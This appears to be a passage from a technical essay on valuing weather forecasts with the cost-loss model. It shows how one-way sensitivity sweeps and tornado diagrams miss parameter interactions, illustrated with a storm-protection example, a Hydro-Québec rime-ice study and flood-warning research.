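A wider range does not solve this problem in a tornado diagram, because the diagram uses only the two end points. With costs of $10,000 and $100,000, the forecast is worth $3,640 and $4,400, which gives a bar only $760 long. Both ends are well below the base value of $9,400, and the peak of $13,440 does not appear. Kozlova and Yeomans list this failure to show curved relationships as a limitation of tornado diagrams. An analyst who ignored short bars, as *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* suggests, would dismiss protective cost as unimportant. One remedy, which Pannell credits to a referee, is to use the highest and lowest results anywhere in the range. The bar for C would then run from $3,640 to $13,440.

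The same weakness matters when analysts use one-way sweeps as a first screen. Pannell Discussions recommends varying each parameter alone, keeping about six with the largest effects, and then running the model for every combination of their low, middle and high values. This saves much work, and the later runs allow for interactions that the one-way sweeps miss. But those runs leave out any parameter that the screen wrongly discarded. Calculating a few points between the extremes takes little extra work and would have kept protective cost in the analysis.

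### One curve on three axes

Sweeps of REV often appear as three panels, one each for cost, effectiveness and loss. Because C, e and L affect REV only through r, the panels show the same curve on three different horizontal axes. High REV in all three should therefore not be counted as three separate tests of the forecast's value.

In the cost panel, r rises in proportion to C. In the other two panels, r falls as e or L rises, so the curve runs in the opposite direction and is stretched differently. The table lists four points on the storm forecast's curve and shows how to reach each from the base case by changing C, e or L alone.

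| r | By changing C | By changing e | By changing L | REV | Dollar value, changing C | Dollar value, changing e or L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.139 | $33,333 | 0.9 | $600,000 | 0.54 | $11,067 | $16,600 |
| 0.208 | $50,000 | 0.6 | $400,000 | 0.49 | $9,400 | $9,400 |
| 0.313 | $75,000 | 0.4 | $266,667 | 0.42 | $6,900 | $4,600 |
| 0.417 | $100,000 | 0.3 | $200,000 | 0.31 | $4,400 | $2,200 |

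Together, the three 50 per cent sweeps show only that REV never falls below 0.31 for ratios between 0.10 and 0.42. The effectiveness and loss panels cover exactly the same ratios, from 0.139 to 0.417, and the cost panel covers 0.104 to 0.313. All three panels also share any error in the curve. If the forecast did unusually well in the years used to test it, REV will be too high in every panel, and comparing the panels will not reveal the error.

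The dollar values contain more information. Doubling C and halving e both raise r to 0.417, but the forecast is worth $4,400 in the first case and $2,200 in the second, because halving e also halves the loss that the forecast can help avoid. The three dollar panels therefore show two different curves, one for C and one shared by e and L. To test the REV result independently, an analyst would have to change something other than r, such as the set of years or the base rate.

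### De-icing crews at Hydro-Québec

*A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (Bodnar and colleagues, September 2025) varies cost, effectiveness and loss one at a time. The researchers took an AI weather model from the company Silurian AI and trained it further on observations from Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electricity utility. One of the model's tasks was to predict rime ice, which forms when cloud droplets freeze onto a surface and can build up on power lines until they sag or break.

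The rime observations came from 14 stations at altitude, near steep slopes. Each station has a probe that vibrates more slowly as ice collects on it. When the frequency falls by a set amount, the probe heats up, sheds the ice and records one cycle. For the de-icing decision, an event is a 24-hour period with at least one such cycle.

The model achieved an average precision of 0.72 when forecasting rime ice a day ahead. Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by an event, and average precision combines its values across all warning thresholds. A forecast that ranked the periods at random would score about the base rate, so 0.72 is a strong result for a rare event. But the score does not include costs or measure how many hits and false alarms the forecast would produce at the threshold that suits the utility.

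Bodnar and colleagues used the cost-loss model with partial protection to estimate the forecast's value. Sending a crew costs $50,000, icing without a crew costs $400,000 and a crew prevents 60 per cent of that loss. The storm firm has the same C, e and L, so the threshold is also 20.8 per cent. The utility compares this threshold with the chance of icing during the whole day, which the study calculates from the forecast's hourly probabilities by treating the hours as independent. An average chance of just under 1 per cent an hour is then enough to send a crew. Because icing tends to come in spells, this calculation can overstate the chance of any icing during the day.

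The default parameter table and the sensitivity figure both label L as "avoidable loss", although the threshold formula multiplies L by effectiveness. The reported threshold of 20.8 per cent is correct only if $400,000 is the whole loss. If $400,000 were the avoidable loss, the threshold would be 50,000/400,000, or 12.5 per cent. A utility that misread L this way would leave effectiveness out of its calculation and send crews too often.

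#### Checking the reported costs

The study divides the forecast's saving of $17,151 by the maximum possible saving of $30,009, which does give its REV of 57.2 per cent. Its baseline differs from the default policy used so far, which always makes the same choice. Bodnar and colleagues apply the 20.8 per cent threshold to historical icing probabilities case by case, so under their baseline crews can go out in some cases and stay back in others.

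The reported costs do not match the stated base rate of 8.7 per cent. With perfect information, the utility would pay $50,000 for a crew and $160,000 in unavoidable damage each time ice formed, and nothing otherwise. The average cost would be 0.087 × $210,000, or $18,270, which is less than half the reported $39,055. An average of $39,055 implies a base rate of about 18.6 per cent.

| Policy | Cost at a base rate of 8.7% | Cost at a base rate of 18.6% | Reported cost |
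|---|---|---|---|
| Never send a crew | $34,800 | $74,400 | – |
| Always send a crew | $63,920 | $79,760 | – |
| Baseline from historical probabilities | – | – | $69,064 |
| Forecast | – | – | $51,913 |
| Perfect information | $18,270 | $39,060 | $39,055 |

At the stated base rate, never sending a crew would cost less than any of the three reported policies, including the one with perfect information. This is impossible within the model, because a utility with perfect information could also choose never to send a crew. The $17,151 saving reported for the real forecast is also too large, because at a base rate of 8.7 per cent even perfect information would save only $16,530 compared with never sending a crew.

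At a base rate of 18.6 per cent, the reported costs are in a sensible order, with perfect information cheapest, followed by the forecast, the baseline and the two constant policies. The other base rates in the study do not match the reported costs. It gives 3.68 per cent as an example for rime ice and 13 per cent for icing at wind farms, which would put the cost of perfect information at $7,728 and $27,300. Reading L as the avoidable loss does not explain the reported costs either, because the whole loss would then be $666,667 and perfect information would cost $27,550 at the stated base rate of 8.7 per cent. Bodnar and colleagues report both the costs and the 8.7 per cent but do not reconcile them.

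The REV of 57.2 per cent could still be right if the base rate is the only mistaken figure. In that case the forecast would look even better against the constant default of never sending a crew. That default would cost $74,400, so the forecast would save $22,487 and have an REV of about 64 per cent. If the costs are wrong, however, the REV calculated from them is unsupported.

#### What the one-way figure can support

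The optimal threshold is not robust to changes in dispatch cost (C), effectiveness (e) or loss (L), although Bodnar and colleagues include the one-way figure "to show robustness of REV and the optimal threshold". The threshold equals C/(eL), so it rises in proportion to cost and doubles if effectiveness or loss halves. Raising or lowering one parameter at a time by 50 per cent gives thresholds from 10.4 to 41.7 per cent.

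The REV panels in the figure also show the same curve on three different axes, because cost, effectiveness and loss affect REV only through the ratio r. This is true even though the study's dispatch policy is more complicated than a single threshold. The policy can, for example, require two successive forecasts above the threshold before a crew goes out, and it uses a lower threshold to decide when the alert ends. But each threshold is equal to r or a multiple of it, and the baseline uses r too.

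The study's list of costs shows why the choice of range matters. Using a helicopter adds $75,000 to a dispatch, which raises C by 150 per cent to $125,000 and the threshold to 52 per cent. An increase of this size could be ordinary for lines on steep mountain slopes. For the storm firm, it would reduce the forecast's value from $9,400 to $1,900 a day. A one-way figure would also leave out the case in which a crew needs a helicopter and arrives too late to prevent much of the damage.

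Bodnar and colleagues state that their dollar values are illustrative, chosen "to make the framework concrete rather than to prescribe operational thresholds". They leave out crew travel time between sites and the chance that one failure will set off others, and they list an evaluation with the utility's own costs and losses as a priority for future work. The figure can therefore show how REV responds around the example values. Nobody has established that Hydro-Québec's real ratio is near 0.208, so the figure cannot show that the utility would obtain 57 per cent of the value of a perfect forecast.

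The unresolved base rate also affects the sweeps. With a constant default, REV peaks where r equals s. If the base rate is 18.6 per cent, the peak is close to the base case, and an 11 per cent fall in dispatch cost or a 12 per cent rise in effectiveness or loss would reach it. Beyond that point, making crews more effective would reduce the forecast's dollar value. If the base rate is 8.7 per cent, dispatch cost would have to fall by 58 per cent or the loss more than double to reach the peak, and no possible improvement in effectiveness would be enough. Sweeps of 50 per cent would therefore include the peak in all three panels at the higher base rate but in none at the lower one.

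## Changing the parameters together

The storm firm could be wrong about cost, effectiveness and loss at the same time. It might overestimate the damage storms do and the share of it that protection prevents, while underestimating what protection costs. The one-way sweeps cannot show what the forecast would be worth in that case, because each varies one parameter and holds the other two at their base values.

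If C, e and L vary together, each by up to 50 per cent either way, the ratio r = C/(eL) ranges from 0.046 to 1.25. This is a factor of 27, because each parameter's range covers a factor of 3 and the three factors multiply. Across all the one-way sweeps, r ranged only from 0.104 to 0.417, a factor of 4.

### The eight corners

The three ranges form a cube with one parameter along each axis. The base case is at the centre, the ends of the one-way sweeps are at the centres of the six faces, and each corner has all three parameters at an extreme. The table gives the forecast's value at the corners when the firm uses an adapted rule. "Low" means $25,000 for C, 0.3 for e and $200,000 for L, and "high" means $75,000, 0.9 and $600,000.

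| C | e and L | A | r | Default policy | With the forecast, protects at | Dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Both low | $60,000 | 0.417 | Never protect | 0.60 | $1,100 |
| Low | One low, one high (two corners) | $180,000 | 0.139 | Never protect | 0.60 | $8,300 |
| Low | Both high | $540,000 | 0.046 | Always protect | 0.13 or 0.60 | $9,940 |
| High | Both low | $60,000 | 1.25 | Never protect | No forecast | $0 |
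| High | One low, one high (two corners) | $180,000 | 0.417 | Never protect | 0.60 | $3,300 |
| High | Both high | $540,000 | 0.139 | Never protect | 0.60 | $24,900 |

At six of the eight corners, r lies between 0.13 and 0.60, as it does in the base case. The firm would never protect without a forecast, and with one it protects on the 10 per cent of days when the storm probability is 0.60. The forecast is therefore worth 0.1 × (0.6A − C). With all three parameters high, that is 0.1 × ($324,000 − $75,000), or $24,900. With all three low, it is 0.1 × ($36,000 − $25,000), or $1,100.

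When protection is cheap and both e and L are high, the firm would protect every day if it had no forecast. With the forecast, it can skip protection on the 70 per cent of days when the storm probability is 0.02. Each skipped day saves $25,000 in protection and adds $10,800 in expected damage, a net gain of $14,200, so the forecast is worth 0.7 × $14,200 = $9,940 per day.

When protection is expensive and both e and L are low, protecting costs $75,000 and prevents only $60,000 of damage. The firm should not protect even if a storm is certain, so the forecast is worth nothing.

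The one-way sweeps gave values from $2,200 to $16,600. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* objects to reporting such a range as the total uncertainty in a result, because it ignores what happens when more than one input is at its minimum or maximum. When each of the firm's three inputs is set to its minimum or maximum, the range widens to between $0 and $24,900. The highest value within the three input ranges is $30,240, which occurs when e and L are high and C is $54,000, so that r equals the base rate. Neither the sweeps nor the combinations of minimums and maximums include that case.

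The wider range matters if the firm has to pay for the forecast. At a fee of $5,000 a day, the firm would lose money at four of the eight corners. At the corner where the forecast is worthless, it would lose the whole fee, compared with a largest loss of $2,800 a day in the sweeps.

### Why the one-way effects do not add up

Adding the separate effects shown in a tornado diagram can greatly overstate the effect of changing several parameters together. In the sweeps, halving C raised the forecast's value by $3,740, and raising either e or L by half increased it by $7,200. Adding all three increases to the base value of $9,400 gives $27,540 for the combination most favourable to protection, almost three times the true figure of $9,940.

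| C | e and L | Sum of one-way effects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Both low | −$1,260 | $1,100 |
| Low | One low, one high | $13,140 | $8,300 |
| Low | Both high | $27,540 | $9,940 |
| High | Both low | −$7,500 | $0 |
| High | One low, one high | $6,900 | $3,300 |
| High | Both high | $21,300 | $24,900 |

The sums also rank the corners incorrectly. The highest sum is at the corner with cheap protection, but the forecast is worth most where protection is expensive. Two of the sums are negative, but a forecast's value can't be negative under an adapted rule, because a firm can ignore a useless forecast and follow the default policy.

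Adding the separate effects gives the wrong total because the parameters interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Part of the interaction arises because e and L are multiplied together, so more effective protection is worth more when there is more damage to prevent. With C at its base value, raising both e and L by half makes the forecast worth $27,440, compared with $23,800 if their separate effects are added. Kozlova and Yeomans make the same point about quantity multiplied by price, a basic formula in investment models, where one-way methods miss the joint effects.

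In the crew-staging study by Golkar and colleagues, the parameters are multiplied together, so their separate effects can't simply be added. The central estimate of the gain from sending crews three days ahead instead of five is $21.7 million. Raising only the share of outage time that crews save to its maximum gives about $43 million, and raising only the value of the lost electricity to its maximum gives about $109 million. Adding the two increases to the central estimate gives $130 million, but the correct figure with both at their maximum is $217 million. With both at their minimum, adding the two decreases gives a loss of about $2 million, but the correct figure is a gain of $4.3 million.

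Golkar and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the gain for combinations of the two quantities. In their sensitivity chart, they also vary a third, average electricity demand per customer, from 0.8 to 2 kilowatts. Because demand multiplies the other two, combining all three ranges would widen the range of estimates from fiftyfold to 125-fold, with a low of about $2.9 million and a high of about $362 million.

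For the storm firm, multiplication explains the smaller part of the error at the corner most favourable to protection, and it works in the opposite direction. Most of the error comes from a change in the default policy. When e and L are both high, the firm would protect every day even at the base cost of $50,000. Halving the cost then lowers the forecast's value by $17,500, from $27,440 to $9,940, whereas in the sweep it raised the value by $3,740. No general correction, such as always adjusting the sum upwards, would work for both the crew-staging estimate and the storm forecast.

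### When costlier protection makes the forecast more valuable

Near the base case, a $1 rise in the cost of protection lowers the forecast's value by 10 cents. But when effectiveness is 0.9 and the loss is $600,000, raising the cost from $25,000 to $75,000 increases the forecast's value by $14,960.

As the cost C rises, the forecast's value at first increases by 70 cents for each extra dollar, because the forecast lets the firm skip protection on 70 per cent of days. The value peaks at $30,240 when C reaches $54,000. Above that cost, the firm would never protect without a forecast, so the value falls by 30 cents for each extra dollar. When C reaches $70,200, the firm stops protecting on days with a storm probability of 0.13, and the value then falls by 10 cents for each extra dollar.

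As in the gritting example, the firm is still worse off when protection costs more, but its average daily cost rises less with the forecast (from $21,060 to $35,100) than without it (from $31,000 to $60,000).

If nothing else changes, C must fall by 52 per cent to reach this reversal, so it looked remote in the one-way sweeps. But a 25 per cent fall in C is enough if e and L are each 25 per cent higher, because r is then exactly 0.10, the base rate. Three moderate errors that all lower r can therefore take the firm to a point where further reductions in the cost of protection make the forecast less valuable.

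Averaging over the cube would also hide the reversal. When C goes from low to high, the forecast's value falls by $1,100 if e and L are both low, falls by $5,000 if only one of them is low, and rises by $14,960 if both are high. The average over the four combinations of e and L is a rise of $965, which is not close to the effect in any of them.

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they compare ways of scheduling jobs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a scheduler that runs the job with the least work remaining, which may beat first-come, first-served when the system is busy but only tie with it when the load is light. The guide accepts one-way sweeps as a starting point when there are many parameters and little time, but warns that they cannot detect interactions. It recommends either presenting the conditions separately or estimating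 the interaction explicitly. The storm firm could present them separately by reporting the effect of cost for r above s and for r below s.

### When the forecast becomes worthless

The forecast is worth nothing when the cost of protection is at the top of its range and effectiveness and loss are at the bottom of theirs. In the 50 per cent sweeps, which changed one parameter at a time, the forecast was worth at least $2,200 a day at every point. A firm that relied on the sweeps could therefore wrongly conclude that a free forecast would help it anywhere within its ranges.

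The forecast loses its value well before that corner, because once r exceeds 0.60 the firm should not protect even on its highest forecast. This happens if C is 33 per cent higher than the base value and e and L are each 33 per cent lower. Any two of the three unfavourable 50 per cent changes are also enough. For example, if protection costs $75,000 and prevents 30 per cent of $400,000 in damage, A is $120,000 and r is 0.625. Each of these changes looked harmless when varied alone because r never rose above 0.417.

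Models unrelated to forecasting can behave similarly. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the example of a small network of linked probabilities for a disease and two medical tests. Changing the probability of a positive result on one test alone has only a minor effect on the probability of disease, which increases sharply when both tests' probabilities are raised together.

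In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), Saltelli describes a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. An analyst who changed one input at a time would never see the explosion and might dismiss the inputs that cause it as unimportant.

### The ball and the cube

Saltelli and Annoni put this criticism in geometric terms in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), offering it as "a convincing and possibly definitive argument" against one-at-a-time analysis. They place the base case at the centre of a cube with sides of length 1. A one-way sweep can move at most half a unit from the centre, so all the one-way points lie within a ball of radius one half, which touches the centre of each face but does not reach the corners.

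With three parameters, the ball has a volume of π/6, so it fills about 52 per cent of the cube. This share falls quickly as the number of parameters grows, because the corners move further from the centre while the faces stay half a unit away. With ten parameters, the cube has 1,024 corners, each about 1.6 units from the centre, and the ball fills 0.25 per cent of the cube.

Even these figures overstate how much of the space one-way analysis explores, since the sweeps follow only a few lines through the ball. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), which applies sensitivity analysis to a standard model of lithium-ion batteries, calls the ten-parameter figure "a very generous upper bound estimate". The octahedron whose corners are the end points of the sweeps is a closer fit. With three parameters it fills a sixth of the cube, and with five it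 fills less than 1 per cent.

For the storm firm, r stays between 0.104 and 0.417 throughout this octahedron, the same limits as in the sweeps. Higher costs therefore always lower the forecast's value there, and the forecast is always worth something. The ball extends slightly into the region where higher costs raise the forecast's value, but it contains no point where the forecast is worthless.

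However, the volume missed is a poor guide to how badly one-way analysis will mislead the firm. The ball fills 52 per cent of the cube whether the parameters vary by 25 per cent or by 50 per cent. With 25 per cent ranges, adding the one-way effects is wrong by $900 at seven of the eight corners and by $3,150 at the eighth. With 50 per cent ranges, the errors run from $2,360 to $17,600. The larger cube extends well past the points where the default policy changes and where the firm stops protecting altogether.

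Most of the larger cube behaves like the base case. If all combinations in it are equally likely, the forecast has no value in about 3 per cent of them, and r is below the base rate in about 7 per cent. In the remaining 90 per cent, the firm would never protect without a forecast and gains by using one. The products of e and L still cause errors there, but each effect has the same sign as in the one-way sweeps.

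The volume that one-way analysis misses does not matter if a model has no interactions. The result is then a sum of separate effects, one for each parameter, and complete one-way curves are enough to calculate it anywhere in the cube. Saltelli and colleagues also accept one-way analysis for linear models, but they could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed. About a third of the papers changed inputs one at a time in their sensitivity analysis.

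Writing for UABDivulga, Saltelli compares exploring so little of a ten-input model to "a state of total blindness". That is too strong for the three-parameter storm model, because the firm can work out from the model's formula where the policy changes. The comparison would be fairer if the firm also doubted the three storm probabilities and how often each occurs, because there would then be eight uncertain parameters and the ball would fill only 1.6 per cent of the volume.

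### Are the corners plausible?

An analyst could dismiss the corners because three estimates will rarely all be wrong by the maximum amount in the most damaging direction. Suppose the firm follows Pannell's advice and chooses ranges that each have a 10 per cent chance of missing the true value, split equally between the two ends. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three parameters lie at or beyond their unfavourable ends is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

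This is a good reason not to treat the corner values as likely outcomes. It is a weaker defence of the one-way sweeps, because the policy changes well before the corners. The forecast is already worthless when all three parameters are 33 per cent worse than expected, and the effect of cost reverses when all three are 25 per cent better. The likelihood of such combinations also depends on whether the errors tend to occur together, and separate ranges for C, e and L do not show this.

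Modellers have reasons to favour the reply whatever the evidence. In the 2017 preprint of their review, Saltelli and colleagues note that modellers are often comfortable with the baseline and reluctant to move far from it. Wide ranges can also produce results a client does not want to hear, such as that a project might bring either large gains or large losses. In the published review, they warn that analysts may adjust the input ranges until the results look better, and recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated them. The firm should therefore decide which combinations are plausible before it calculates what the forecast is worth in each.

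The most useful evidence would be records that give the cost of protection, the damage and the share of damage prevented for the same storms. With separate 50 per cent ranges for e and L, the avoidable loss could be anything from $60,000 to $540,000. Records of similar sites with and without protection might narrow that range considerably, even if they could not give e and L separately. If the firm has no such records, it could ask engineers about combinations, such as how much damage protection would prevent in a storm that would otherwise cost $600,000.

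The firm can rule out either problem without knowing the whole joint distribution. If C could be as high as $75,000, the forecast has value as long as A is above $125,000. The reversal is harder to exclude. If C could be as low as $25,000, A would have to be below $250,000, which is barely above the base estimate of $240,000. But if the firm has a binding quote showing that protection will cost at least $54,000, r cannot fall below the base rate anywhere in the cube, and the firm can rule out the reversal without learning more about e or L.

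## When the parameters depend on each other or on the forecast

Cost, effectiveness and loss are rarely independent, although the eight corners combine them as if they were. A firm that spends more usually gets more protection, a storm that does twice the damage may also break through the defences, and an earlier warning gives people more time but is more likely to be wrong. An analyst who changes one parameter and holds the others fixed may therefore be valuing the forecast for a combination of parameters that cannot occur.

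### Costlier protection usually prevents more

The one-way sweep raised the storm firm's protective cost from $50,000 to $75,000 but held effectiveness at 0.6, so the firm paid 50% more for the same protection. That makes sense if its contractor has raised prices. But if the firm spends the extra $25,000 on more shutters and a larger crew, effectiveness should rise too. The table compares the sweep with three protection packages whose effectiveness rises in proportion to their cost.

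| C | e | r | Dollar value of the forecast | Value if e stays at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.3 | 0.208 | $4,700 | $13,140 |
| $50,000 | 0.6 | 0.208 | $9,400 | $9,400 |
| $75,000 | 0.9 | 0.208 | $14,100 | $6,900 |

With the packages, r and REV stay the same and the forecast is worth more as protection gets more expensive, the opposite of the sweep's result. Assuming proportional returns is generous, since the last $25,000 will usually buy less protection than the first. Even so, the forecast is worth more with the $75,000 package than in the base case if that package prevents at least 71 per cent of the damage. Before sweeping C, the firm should decide whether it wants to test a change in price or a change in how much protection it buys.

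Evacuation is both highly protective and expensive. Kaplan (2026), in *Should We Flee?*, compared US counties under hurricane evacuation orders with similarly affected areas that did not evacuate. The evacuated counties had fewer deaths, but also lower personal income, lower employment and fewer businesses into the second year after the storm. An estimate of C that covered only transport and shelter would miss these losses. A planner who lowered C to the cost of telling people to stay indoors could not assume that that order would save as many lives as an evacuation.

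Protective spending can also depend on the forecast. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied every hurricane that made landfall in the United States from 2005 to 2022. They found that forecasts drive spending on protection, and that total damage rose significantly when forecasters underpredicted a storm. People who prepare more for a worse forecast have no single C or e, so an analyst needs a cost and an effectiveness for each forecast they might receive.

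### When large losses meet weak protection

Effectiveness and loss also vary from storm to storm, and the firm has to decide whether to protect before it knows either. Its threshold then depends on the average avoidable loss. Writing E[ ] for an average over storms,

E[A] = E[eL] = E[e]E[L] + Cov(e, L)

The last term is the covariance, the average of (e − E[e]) × (L − E[L]). The covariance is positive if protection tends to work better in more damaging storms, negative if it tends to work worse in them, and zero if effectiveness and loss are independent.

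Suppose protection prevents 30 per cent of the damage in half of all storms and 90 per cent in the other half, and L is $200,000 or $600,000 equally often. Average effectiveness is 0.6 and average L is $400,000, as in the base case, but the average avoidable loss depends on which values occur together.

| Pattern | Covariance | Average A | Threshold r | Dollar value | REV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
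| High e with low L | −$60,000 | $180,000 | 27.8% | $5,800 | 0.45 |
| Independent | 0 | $240,000 | 20.8% | $9,400 | 0.49 |
| High e with high L | $60,000 | $300,000 | 16.7% | $13,000 | 0.52 |

In all three cases, the firm protects on the days when the storm probability is 0.60, but the forecast is worth more than twice as much in the bottom row as in the top one. If the supplier charged $5,000 a day, the firm's net gain would be $800 in the top row and $8,000 in the bottom one. To find out which row it is in, the firm needs records of both effectiveness and loss for each storm, rather than better estimates of each average.

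Physical defences with a design limit probably have a negative covariance. Some evidence comes from *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* (Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao, 2006), a report for the British government based on surveys of flooded households. Households saved a smaller share of their threatened belongings when the water above floor level was deeper. The report also warns that sandbags can make matters worse in water more than a metre deep, because the pressure on the walls may cause structural damage. An organisation that takes stronger measures before stronger storms, however, could have a positive covariance.

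The firm has to average A before it calculates r. If it calculates r for each storm and then averages the results, it can get a very inaccurate threshold. In the bottom row, A is $540,000 in half the storms and $60,000 in the other half, giving ratios of 0.09 and 0.83. Their average is 0.46, almost three times the correct threshold.

Avoidable loss may also vary with the forecast probability. If large storms are easier to see coming, more of the damage will fall on days with a high forecast. Suppose A averages $280,000 for storms that follow a forecast of 0.60 and $180,000 for all others. Because 60 per cent of storms follow the high forecast, the overall average is still $240,000. But the forecast is now worth $11,800 a day instead of $9,400. For each forecast level, the firm should use the average avoidable loss of the storms that follow it.

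### Longer warnings

In *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, Verkade and Werner (2011) measured the trade-off between warning time and accuracy on the White Cart Water, a small river that floods homes in southern Glasgow. They estimated that flooding costs residents an average of £394,695 a year without warnings. They assumed that residents cannot protect their buildings in the few hours available, but can save more of their belongings with more notice. To measure accuracy, they ran a river model over almost eleven years of past data and compared its forecasts with the floods that followed.

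The first four columns of the table give their results for yes/no forecasts. The last two columns, calculated from those results, give the average annual saving compared with having no warnings, for users with cost-loss ratios of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Warning time | Avoidable loss per year | Floods forecast | False alarms | Saving at r = 0.2 | Saving at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £7,824 | 10 of 12 | 0 | £5,216 | £1,304 |
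| 2 hours | £10,055 | 10 of 14 | 2 | £5,458 | £287 |
| 3 hours | £10,566 | 6 of 15 | 2 | £3,099 | −£282 |
| 4 hours | £35,221 | 7 of 14 | 2 | £13,082 | −£503 |
| 5 hours | £44,782 | 8 of 14 | 2 | £19,192 | £0 |
| 6 hours | £44,782 | 6 of 15 | 3 | £12,539 | −£3,583 |

As the warning time increases from one hour to six, the avoidable loss rises almost sixfold, but the share of floods that the model forecasts falls from 83 to 40 per cent. A one-way sweep of effectiveness would combine the avoidable loss of the six-hour warning with the accuracy of the one-hour forecast. At a ratio of 0.2, this impossible combination would save £29,855 a year, more than twice the true figure for six hours.

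Verkade and Werner conclude that a five-hour warning is best for users with ratios up to 0.8 and a one-hour warning is best for those with higher ratios. In their figures, the switch comes slightly lower, at about 0.75. The six-hour warning is worse than the five-hour one at every ratio, because it saves no more belongings and is less accurate.

This comparison keeps r the same at every warning time, which assumes that the cost of responding rises in proportion to the avoidable loss. That may be reasonable if people with more time do more work. But if a user's response costs the same at any warning time, a ratio of 0.8 with one hour's notice falls to 0.14 with five hours' notice, because A is nearly six times as large. The five-hour warning would then save about £21,100 a year, compared with £1,304 for the one-hour warning, so the advice to prefer the shorter warning would be wrong for this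 user. Verkade and Werner acknowledge that a user's ratio may depend on the warning time.

The exact optimum of five hours is also uncertain, because it is based on no more than 15 floods. The five-hour forecasts did better than the three-hour ones, which the researchers attributed to the small sample. They also ran the model on observed rather than forecast rainfall, so the errors would be larger in real use, probably most of all at the longer warning times.

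### From a warning to a response

The avoidable losses in the table already include a guess about how people behave. Verkade and Werner took the saving that would be possible if everyone received a warning and responded fully, and multiplied it by four shares:

- the probability that a forecast comes in time;
- the share of residents available to respond;
- the share of those who do respond;
- the share who respond effectively.

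This method goes back to work by Dennis Parker in 1991. Verkade and Werner used a combined figure of 0.5, based on the target of the Environment Agency, which runs flood warnings in England.

Tunstall and colleagues tested the method against what 341 households said they had saved or lost in real floods. Only 38 per cent had received any kind of warning. The report estimates that belongings make up 52 per cent of the potential damage to a home and that people can move 41 per cent of those belongings by value. Households saved 55 per cent of what was at risk with less than eight hours' warning and 71 per cent with more. For the shorter warning, the shares multiply to

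0.52 × 0.41 × 0.38 × 0.55 = 4.5 per cent of the total damage

The longer warning reduces flood damage by an average of 5.8 per cent. For a home that would otherwise suffer £30,000 of damage, this is an average saving of £1,726, compared with £1,337 for the shorter warning. The longer warning would lose this advantage if the share of households receiving it fell from 38 per cent to below about 29 per cent.

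The last two shares in the calculation multiply to between 21 and 27 per cent of movable belongings, about half the 50 per cent that Verkade and Werner assumed. If residents of southern Glasgow responded like the households in the survey, every saving in the White Cart table would be roughly half as large.

Small errors in several shares compound into a large error in their product. If an analyst overestimates each of four shares by 10 per cent, the product is 46 per cent too high. The storm firm's effectiveness of 0.6 could itself be the product of four shares of about 88 per cent each: how often the crew arrives in time, how much of the site it covers, how much of the work it does properly and how often the finished protection holds. An engineer could easily be wrong by ten percentage points about each share. If one is really 78 per cent, the forecast's value falls from $9,400 to about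 $7,800 a day. If all four are 78 per cent, effectiveness is only 0.37 and the value falls to about $3,900 a day.

The shares also depend on one another. Tunstall and colleagues found that 55 per cent of households that had experienced indoor flooding before had received a warning, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The experienced households also saved more of their belongings. Multiplying average shares leaves out this link, just as multiplying average effectiveness by average loss leaves out the covariance. Some shares may also describe behaviour poorly. Earlier users of the method had assumed that 15 to 25 per cent of households could not move their belongings, for reasons such as illness or age. In the survey, households with an ill or disabled member were as likely as others to save something.

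Many people also act without a warning. Warned households saved belongings worth £2,373 on average, but unwarned households saved £1,552. The report suggests that the benefit of a warning could be the difference, £821, or about a third of what the warned households saved. On that basis, warnings would prevent only about 1.5 to 2 per cent of the total damage. This may be an overestimate, because the warned households' greater experience could explain some of the difference.

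These shares affect large budgets. Parker, McCarthy and Tunstall (2007) report in *New insights into the benefits of flood warnings* that survey results allowed the Environment Agency to recalibrate the model behind a £300 million investment in flood warnings. Estimates for whole continents are even less certain. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* summarises a 2015 analysis of the European Flood Awareness System, which put the return on each euro between €4 and €409. Most of the uncertainty came from the avoided losses, because people might respond to warnings in many different ways.

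### When false alarms reduce the response

People may stop responding if too many warnings turn out to be false, so the forecaster's choice of threshold can affect how much protection a warning produces. Roulston and Smith added this effect to their model of the boy who cried wolf. The villagers act on a share q of his warnings (the compliance rate), and acting prevents the whole loss, so A equals L.

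When the probability of a wolf is p, a warning saves an average of q(pL − C) compared with no response. Villagers who ignore the warning gain no protection but also spend nothing. Lower mitigation effectiveness, by contrast, reduces the protection but not the cost. If q is the same whatever the boy does, he should still shout whenever p is above r. Households that never receive a flood warning also pay nothing to respond, so an analyst who reduces A to allow for them should reduce C as well.

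The best threshold changes if compliance depends on it. In their simplest case, Roulston and Smith assume that all forecast probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common and that q equals the warning threshold, t. A boy who shouts at 10 per cent gets a response one time in ten, and a boy who waits until he is certain always gets one. Averaging the saving over all forecasts above t gives

Average saving = tL(1 − t)[(1 + t)/2 − r]

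If r is close to zero, this is L(t − t³)/2. Its slope is zero when 3t² = 1, so the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 per cent. A user whose protection costs almost nothing would normally act on almost any probability, but here the forecaster should warn only when the probability exceeds this threshold.

The village's ratio of 0.1 gives a best threshold of about 59 per cent. If the boy shouts only at or above that threshold, the village saves an average of $101 per forecast, compared with $24 at a threshold of 10 per cent. Raising the threshold therefore recovers some of the value lost through mistrust, but the village still saves less than half of the $243 it would save at 10 per cent with full compliance.

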